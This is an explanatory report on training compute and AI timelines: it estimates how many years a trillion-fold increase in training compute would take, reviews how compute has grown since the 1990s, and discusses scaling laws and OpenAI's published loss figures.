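# Training compute and AI timelines: what a trillion times more computation could build, and what that implies for alignment research

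## Training compute and the trillion-fold question

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic it takes to train an AI model. Forecasters use it to estimate how soon much more powerful AI might arrive, because it is one of the few inputs to AI progress that anyone can count. To estimate a date, they need to know how much compute a given kind of AI would take to train and how fast developers are increasing the compute they use for training. The date matters for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work. If alignment methods must be ready before anyone can build AI that would be dangerous without them, forecasts based on compute also estimate how long researchers have to develop those methods.

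*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses a thought experiment to make the question of how much compute is required concrete enough to debate. It imagines a "Compute Fairy" who visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer 10^12 times faster. (An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion.) The deep learning boom still happens over the next five years, but with far more computation. In our world, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10^23 operations, and OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 with about as many. In the fairy's world, each project uses 10^35. Academic projects that took 10^20 operations take 10^32, about three hundred million times what GPT-3 took in ours. Kokotajlo later added that memory and bandwidth grow by the same factor.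 Otherwise the extra speed would be much less useful, since a model has to fit in memory and a processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data.

Kokotajlo then asked what AI projects could build in this world, and how likely it is that transformative AI would appear there by the end of 2020. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It need not resemble a human mind or be a single system. He imagined five projects, ranging from a game-playing network the size of a human brain to a rerun of evolution, and put the probability of transformative AI by that date at 90%.

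The fairy's 10^35 is 10^23 multiplied by a trillion. It is also close to the median of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's probability distribution over the compute that a transformative model would need, so her forecast corresponds to an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo estimates that someone who answers 80% but otherwise agrees with Cotra should expect transformative AI around 2040 rather than around 2050.

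Forecasters more often start with a technology and ask how much compute it would need, but a reader's review under the post gives a good reason to fix the compute first and ask what it could build. If you start from an imagined technology, such as a detailed simulation of a brain, you assume that it is a sensible use of the compute it requires. It may not be, because the same compute might produce something better or achieve the same end more easily. Starting from a fixed amount of compute makes you consider these alternatives.

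Kokotajlo meant his second question as a proxy for a narrower one, which is how likely it is that 10^35 operations or fewer would be enough to train a transformative model with the ideas of 2020. But the fairy speeds up everybody's experiments as well as the big training runs, and researchers get five years to learn from them. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the comments that learning algorithms that computers discover will eventually beat the ones people design, and a trillion times more compute would allow a great deal of that kind of search. So a person who answers 90% may be counting partly on ideas that nobody had in 2020, and their answer to the narrower question should usually be somewhat lower.

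### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse because writers often abbreviate both as "FLOPs". Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (about 10^20).

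For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. In the forward pass, when the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error, takes about twice as many operations, so it adds four.

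GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the same calculation. Kokotajlo's 10^23 is thus a round number, low by a factor of three, and 10^35 is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 rather than 12, a small difference on this scale. The same rule also gives a sense of how large a model the fairy's 10^35 FLOP could train. If OpenAI had enlarged GPT-3's parameters and its training text by the same factor until training took that much computation, the model would have had about 10^17 parameters and trained on about 1.7 × 10^17 tokens, each some 560,000 times the original.

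The rule omits some of the computation used for attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the others. The omitted part depends on how much text the model handles at once. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at under 10% of total compute for the models of that time, but the omission grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues treated it as small only when the network's internal width exceeds a twelfth of the number of tokens in view.

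In mixture-of-experts models, a newer design, only some of the parameters are used for each token, so *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active ones. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion in the formula would overstate the figure about thirty-fold.

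Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and learns from their scores, needs a different multiplier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses ten operations per parameter per generated token: two to generate the attempt, two to compare it with a fixed reference copy of the model, and six to update the model. Without the reference copy, the figure is eight.

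Researchers who lack the details of a model can estimate its training compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis, applied both methods to AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the hardware method gave 0.0058. The two methods don't always agree this closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a question that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

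### What training compute leaves out

"Training compute" here means the computation used in the run that produces the finished model, but developers use many more chips than that run occupies. Before the run, they use research compute to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Afterwards, they use inference compute to answer users' requests. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, because it requires no backward pass.

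Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs at 9.6% of that $5 billion. They found shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the operations is probably somewhat larger, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

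Measuring progress only by the compute used in final training runs can make a developer appear to go backwards. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's stock of AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the R&D half, they used less than 1% of the world's AI compute over the year. This figure is rough because it combines shares from different years and treats spending as if it were capacity. But with a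 share this small, developers can make training compute grow faster than the supply of chips for quite a while by giving the biggest run a larger share.

Forecasters follow the compute used to train a single model. OpenAI argued in 2018 that this number is the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The speed of one chip and the size of the largest data centre are worse guides, because developers could not always make a single training run use all the chips they had.

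### The 2020 baseline

How much "a trillion times more compute" is depends on the starting point. Kokotajlo started from the largest projects of 2020, which used about 10^23 FLOP, and arrived at 10^35 FLOP. This report uses the phrase in his sense from here on. A reader today might instead start from the largest current models. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer models whose developers publish no figures may have used more. A trillion times Grok 4's compute is about 5 × 10^38 FLOP, or about five thousand times Kokotajlo's figure.

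The starting knowledge would change too. Kokotajlo asked what people could do with the ideas of 2020. It is easier to answer "yes" for today's ideas and 5 × 10^38 FLOP, because people would have both more knowledge and more compute. A high probability on that question is therefore no evidence for his 90%.

Reaching 10^35 would take 200 million times Grok 4's training compute, a gap of 8.3 orders of magnitude. Developers have therefore covered more than a quarter of the original twelve since 2020.

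### From a growth rate to a number of years

Suppose training compute multiplies by a constant factor g every year. After t years it has grown by g^t, and setting this equal to 10^12 gives

years = 12 / log10(g)

The denominator is the number of orders of magnitude that training compute gains in a year, and estimates of it differ widely. OpenAI found that the compute behind well-known AI results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and much faster afterwards. Its original figure for the fast period was a doubling every 3.5 months, as quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a factor of 5 a year for the largest language models since 2020, and 2.5 a year for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gave a factor of about 4 a year for the largest models of every kind after 2018.

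| Growth | OOMs a year | Years for one OOM | Years for 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 0.15 | 6.6 | about 80 |
| 2.5× a year | 0.40 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 4× a year | 0.60 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 5× a year | 0.70 | 1.4 | 17 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (nearly 11× a year) | 1.03 | 1.0 | about 12 |

A trillion-fold increase in training compute could take anywhere from about twelve years to about eighty, depending on the annual growth rate. Because the time is calculated by dividing by the logarithm of that rate, errors matter most when growth is slow. Slowing from 5× to 4× a year adds three years, while slowing from 2.5× a year to a doubling every two years adds fifty. Mistaking growth in chip sales for growth in training compute gives an estimate of thirty years instead of seventeen. Which models are included can also matter. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found growth of 4.2× a year without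 two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems and 3.3× with them, a difference of about four years in reaching a trillion-fold increase.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, challenged Kokotajlo on this point in the comments. The long-run trend in the post's graph was about eight orders of magnitude in five decades. At that pace, the world would reach the fairy's level of compute about 75 years after 2016, compared with about twelve years on OpenAI's faster trend. Demski asked how Kokotajlo could speak of danger by 2030 without relying on the faster trend. Kokotajlo replied that nobody should extrapolate that trend because it was too steep to last. He was assuming something closer to the historical pace, plus a rise in spending as transformative AI approached. He said his post addressed only how much compute would be enough, not how quickly the world would get there.

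One can settle how much compute transformative AI requires without knowing how fast training compute will grow, but the growth rate determines how many years apart two forecasts are when they disagree about the requirement. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs 10^32 FLOP and one who thinks it needs 10^35 will predict dates about four years apart if both expect training compute to grow fivefold a year. If both expect it to double every two years, their dates will be about twenty years apart.

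## How training compute has grown since the 1990s

Forecasters estimate growth rates by fitting lines to compute estimates for past models, but they have few estimates for the 1990s. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected figures for 123 milestone systems, but their fit for the years before 2010 uses only 19. The fitted line rises from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010. It gives roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP for 1992, when Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, and about 2 × 10^12 for 1998, the year of LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten digits. These values describe a typical notable system of the time, and TD-Gammon and LeNet-5 themselves could easily be a factor of ten above or below the line.

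Over this period training compute doubled about every 21 months, or grew 1.5× a year. That is close to Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, so better computers could account for most of the growth without anyone spending much more. OpenAI found much the same pace in data going back to the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. The booms and busts in AI funding are barely visible in that data. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these older systems, because many papers leave out hardware details.

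### The change of pace around 2010

Training compute doubled about every 21 months before deep learning (training networks with many layers) took off, and about every six months afterward. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump in compute at the transition, and their estimate of the later growth rate barely changes if the new era starts in 2012 instead of 2010.

Researchers had begun to use different hardware, and more of it. Before 2012, few trained networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. According to OpenAI, most large projects used one to eight of these chips until 2014, then ten to a hundred until 2016. Using more helped little at first, because each extra chip sped up training by less than the one before. Then researchers found ways to use many more chips effectively, for example by processing very large batches of examples at each step, and specialised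 AI chips with faster connections became available.

Epoch AI gives these estimates for well-known models at or near the record of their day:

| Model | Developer | Released | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | Sept 2012 | classifies images | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | Jan 2016 | plays Go | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | Oct 2019 | plays StarCraft | 1.1 × 10^23 |
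| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | writes text | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | writes text | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | handles text and images | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | handles text and images | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | handles text and images | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | handles text, images and speech | 5.0 × 10^26 |

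Training compute rose about a billionfold from AlexNet to Grok 4, an average of 5.1× a year over just under 13 years. It grew about 12× a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Lee, 3.2× a year from AlphaGo Lee to GPT-3, and 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

### How reliable the estimates are

For older research, a paper usually describes the network well enough for someone to count the operations. For newer models the hardware method often has to do. OpenAI stated that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image generator ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. Epoch AI combined this with the chip's peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumed that the run achieved 30% of it:

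2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The 30% is a guess. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak speed, so the estimate could be too low by a factor of about 1.7. Epoch AI also had to guess the numerical precision OpenAI used, which affects the estimate because the chip runs faster with shorter numbers.

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before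 they answer, because their scores also reflect the compute they use while answering. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it thinks all three used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had a compute figure for only 44 of about 70 notable new models from 2023. Epoch AI's own lists can also disagree. One puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and another at 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much.

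Epoch AI's training compute estimates could be off by a factor of 3 if labeled "confident", 10 if "likely" and 30 if "speculative". If training compute grows 5× a year, an error of a factor of 3 shifts a date by about eight months, and a factor of 30 shifts it by about two years. A threefold error in Grok 4's figure would change average annual growth since AlexNet only slightly, from 5.1× to about 4.7× or 5.5×.

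### Why the fitted growth rates differ

Choices about which models and years to include have had a larger effect:

| Fit | Models and years | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 prominent results, 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | very large models, late 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
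| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at any time, 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | the same after 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | leading language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

OpenAI's steep trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated that training it took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of notable models now puts the figure at 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less. The estimates may differ over whether to count the practice games, since Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that simulating games took most of the computation. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute grew by an average of 12× a year using OpenAI's figure, but 4.2× using the newer one.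 The revision doesn't change the rapid growth up to early 2016, because AlphaGo Lee is still on the steep line. But on the current list, no model from 2017 used more compute than Google's translation system of September 2016.

Sevilla and colleagues, who worked with the higher figure, had another explanation. They saw two parallel trends from late 2015 on. The training compute of ordinary models kept doubling about every six months, while that of a group of very large corporate models, beginning with AlphaGo, started about a hundred times higher and doubled about every ten months. A single trend line from the small models of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017 overstates the growth rate because it includes a one-off jump in budgets. Starting the line among the very large models has the opposite effect, and led Alex Lyzhov to conclude in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used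 only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

The two-trend account fits the data, but it is fragile. The slower trend is based on 16 models, and the interval for its doubling time is 8 to 17 months. Sevilla and colleagues chose these models by intuition, then found a statistical rule to justify the choice. Epoch AI has since dropped the division and now tracks the ten largest models at any time.

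Training compute for language models grew 9.5× a year because they started with far less than the largest game-playing and image systems and were catching up. Once they had caught up, around the time of GPT-3, growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5× a year.

Data up to mid-2020 showed training compute growing 3.2× a year for notable models in general and 6.9× a year for the ten largest, and a forecaster at the time would have had difficulty choosing between these rates. Over ten years, the two projections differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Epoch AI checked its later range of 4× to 5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra's, and both models fall within those ranges. Extending the same projection to July 2025 gives 4 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and Grok 4 falls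 near the lower end of that range.

### Why the 2018 rate did not last

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, more than forty thousand times as much as Grok 4. OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several more years, but warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips.

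Hardware budgets would have limited tenfold annual growth in training compute within a decade. OpenAI believed that the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars, and it estimated the world's total hardware budget at a trillion dollars a year. Suppose that a cluster cost $5 million, that compute had to grow tenfold each year, and that a dollar bought 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run trend. The cluster would have cost a trillion dollars after about six years, or after nearly eight if runs had also become 50% longer each year.

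Growth in training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that until then developers' experiments had been small compared with the computing power already available, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that it was worthwhile. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to get.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

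Epoch AI found that, for the largest models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53×, and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Together these multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers don't report all three quantities for every model. Measured in orders of magnitude, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Among the five largest models at any time, extra chips account for closer to half.

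Developers may also be getting closer to their chips' peak speed. The trend is about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models have usable data. A chip does more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a switch to a shorter format counts as a faster chip in the figure for chip speed.

Most of this growth came from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs, with hardware costs spread over the hardware's useful life, has grown 2.4× a year since 2016. The number of chip-hours in a run has grown at a similar rate, about 2.6× a year, because developers have used more chips and trained for longer. Developers have therefore paid about the same for an hour on a leading chip, while each new generation has done more computation in that hour. A more recent estimate from Epoch AI is that training costs are rising faster,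 at 3.5× a year.

Of the three, the length of a run has the least room to grow. AlexNet trained for less than a week. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

### The record since Grok 4

If the trend from GPT-3 had continued, the largest training run by autumn 2026 would have used between 2 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 FLOP. No published estimate is close to that range. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known run. Epoch's growth rate of 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, is therefore weak evidence about the newest closed models, many of which have no compute estimate.

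This silence has two possible explanations. The first is that developers may have trained much larger models without publishing the details. They have had the means to do so. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running overview of its research, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, and that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

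Developers may also have stopped putting so much of their compute into one giant run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run. According to the article, xAI gave Grok 4 more training data than any earlier model had received, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. That result gives developers less reason to attempt record-size runs. This second explanation has better support for 2025, when GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor. The published record can't settle the question for 2026, so extending the 5× trend to the present means assuming that it held.

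### The trillion-fold increase that has already happened

A trillionth of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^14 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of notable models gives nearly the same figure, 4.8 × 10^14, for the variational autoencoder, an image generator from the University of Amsterdam dated December 2013. This network learns to compress a picture into a few numbers and can then turn new numbers into new pictures. Its inventors, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, used it to produce small grey images of handwritten digits and faces. Epoch's figure matches the upper limit OpenAI gave in 2018, so the true amount may be lower. A University of Montreal network that sorted small images into categories had used a similar amount, 3.5 × 10^14, in May 2010. Grok 4, by contrast, can hold a conversation, write working programs, solve advanced mathematics problems and answer questions about a photograph.

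So two models released less than twelve years apart differ a trillion-fold in training compute. But neither early network was the largest of its time, and comparing a small model with a record-holder exaggerates the pace of growth. A Johns Hopkins University language model had already used 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP in September 2010, and Grok 4 used about ten billion times more than that. The record probably passed 5 × 10^14 FLOP around 2000, if the largest systems then were as far above the trend line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues as the Johns Hopkins model was. By this rough estimate, the record took about 25 years to grow a trillion-fold, and much of that time fell in the slow era.

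Training data and methods also changed a great deal. The Amsterdam network learned from thousands of small pictures, while Grok 4 learned from a large part of the text on the internet. In between, researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. These inventions needed very little compute. Epoch AI lists the original transformer of 2017 at 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP and an early test of Adam at 6.2 × 10^14, about as much as the Amsterdam image generator. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to greater scale, which leaves about a third for other changes.

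This makes the real increase a poor test of the imaginary one in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Kokotajlo imagines the speed-up arriving overnight, whereas real compute grew gradually and ideas improved along with it. Nobody knows what the methods of 2013 would have produced with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The absence of a second industrial revolution after a real trillion-fold increase also doesn't count against Kokotajlo's 90%, which applies to a specific amount of compute, 10^35 FLOP, that no known run has come near.

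## What more compute has bought so far

Asking what a trillion times more compute could build assumes that extra compute makes models more capable. For language models, much of the evidence for this comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average over all tokens of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 100% would have a loss of zero.

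### Two scaling laws and a correction

Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, found in 2020 that loss follows a power law in compute, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For models of the best size for their compute budget, the fitted line was

loss = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Because the exponent is so small, ten times more compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, but some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss also followed power laws in the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the number of training tokens (0.095), as long as nothing else held the model back.

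The 2020 paper recommended spending most new compute on bigger models. It advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, training it on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models at DeepMind, they found that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on an exam covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%. The same amount of compute can therefore produce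 noticeably different abilities, depending on how developers use it.

Their formula has three terms:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Both fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow, but the 1.69 stays, because it is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. For example, a model can't reliably predict what name a novelist will give a new character, no matter how much text it was trained on.

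Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in this fit. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, their attempt at a replication, they recovered the data for about 240 models from one of the original charts and found that the published formula fitted those points badly. The error ranges were also far too narrow. To justify them, DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, and it had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The corrected formula is

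loss = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The correction doesn't change DeepMind's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

### GPT-3 with a trillion times more compute

Under the 2020 law, multiplying compute by 10^12 multiplies the loss by 10^(−12 × 0.05) = 10^−0.6, or about 0.25. Kokotajlo's figure of a quarter of GPT-3's loss comes from this calculation. The law gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3 and 0.44 for the larger model, so the typical probability (geometric mean) assigned to the correct next token would rise from 17% to 64%.

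Applying the 2022 law requires an assumption about how to divide the compute. Suppose OpenAI made both the model and its training text a million times larger, leaving aside where so much text would come from. The parameter term would fall from 0.061 to 0.0006 and the data term from 0.251 to 0.005, while the floor would stay at 1.69.

| Law | Loss at GPT-3's compute | Loss at a trillion times more | Fall in total loss | Fall in the part above the floor |
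|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 1.76 | 0.44 | 75% | no floor |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 15% | 98% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.01 | 1.82 | 9% | 99% |

The totals in the first row can't be compared with the others because OpenAI and DeepMind used different texts and divided them into tokens differently. The falls can be compared, and they differ widely for the same increase in compute. If the formula includes a floor, a trillion times more compute barely changes the total but removes nearly all the error that any model could remove. Each tenfold increase cuts that removable error by about a third if the developer divides the compute well.

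The law with a floor is the better guide when extrapolating this far. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their compute trend had to fail eventually, because it would predict a lower loss than their data trend allowed for the amount of text involved. They put the conflict at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times what GPT-3 used, though they thought this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The "quarter of GPT-3's loss" figure comes from extending the compute trend more than eleven orders of magnitude past that point. The floor is uncertain too. The correction raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, which cut the removable part of GPT-3's loss from 0.31 to 0.19, and nobody has fitted these formulas to models anywhere near 10^35 FLOP.

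### Why loss does not reveal abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the decisive step of a proof, and one model gives the right token a probability of 1% while a better model gives it 90%. The weaker model can't do the mathematics, but its average loss is only 0.00045 higher. That difference is negligible compared with GPT-3's removable error, but it could be significant for a model with little removable error left.

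So a developer can use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do. A contributor to the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* gave the example of the Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction on which lower scores are better. A model that scores 0.95 is a toy, one at 0.90 is mostly useless, and one at 0.80 is useful, but nothing about the scores makes this obvious. People at OpenAI who believed in scaling in 2015 could not have known that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters.

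The scaling laws support the claim that a much larger model would predict text better, but not that it would have transformative abilities. Anyone who answers Kokotajlo's question therefore needs a further argument, which has to come from the record of what models could do at each level of loss.

### OpenAI publishes its loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released part of that record. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text from its internal codebase that was held back from training. Pachocki measures this in log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The probabilities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

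| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | new results on open mathematical problems |
| expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | unknown |

The drops in loss look small for such large changes in ability. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't claim to know what will come at 0.70. He also doesn't know the floor for this text. If it were 0.6, the model at 0.76 would have removed about half of GPT-4's removable error; if it were 0.3, only about a quarter. He expects that, close to the floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger jumps in ability.

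Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out how little the loss changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was very much lower by GPT-6.2. GPT-4.5, a bigger model, did somewhat better than the models around it, at about the level of the later GPT-5.5. If the graph is right, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did to models after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text.

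The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and he notes that OpenAI held back only a small amount of text for the test. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also explain the flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. If the new tokenizer fitted 5% more text into each token, an equally good model would show a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a real improvement of 0.05 would look like no improvement. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid this problem.

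The test text is another difficulty, because a model trained on more code will predict code better whether or not it improves at anything else. The later drop in loss is easier to trust than the flat stretch, since it is large and came with mathematical results that people outside the company can check. But Mowshowitz doesn't accept that the lower loss must have caused those results, because many other things about the models improved at the same time.

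In the only direct comparison with another company so far, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The turn to reasoning models

The development of reasoning models explains how abilities could grow while pretraining loss barely changed. Developers make these models by training a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning. Pachocki notes that their written reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering the model's loss. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this method to mid-2023, more than a year before the company released a reasoning model.

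By December 2024, some prominent researchers thought that pretraining, the older method, was reaching its limits. Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* discusses a talk in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining as the field knew it would end because developers had used up the text on the internet. Two OpenAI releases in 2025 seemed to support him. GPT-4.5, released in February, disappointed many users. GPT-5, released that summer, was better, though it was probably trained with less compute.

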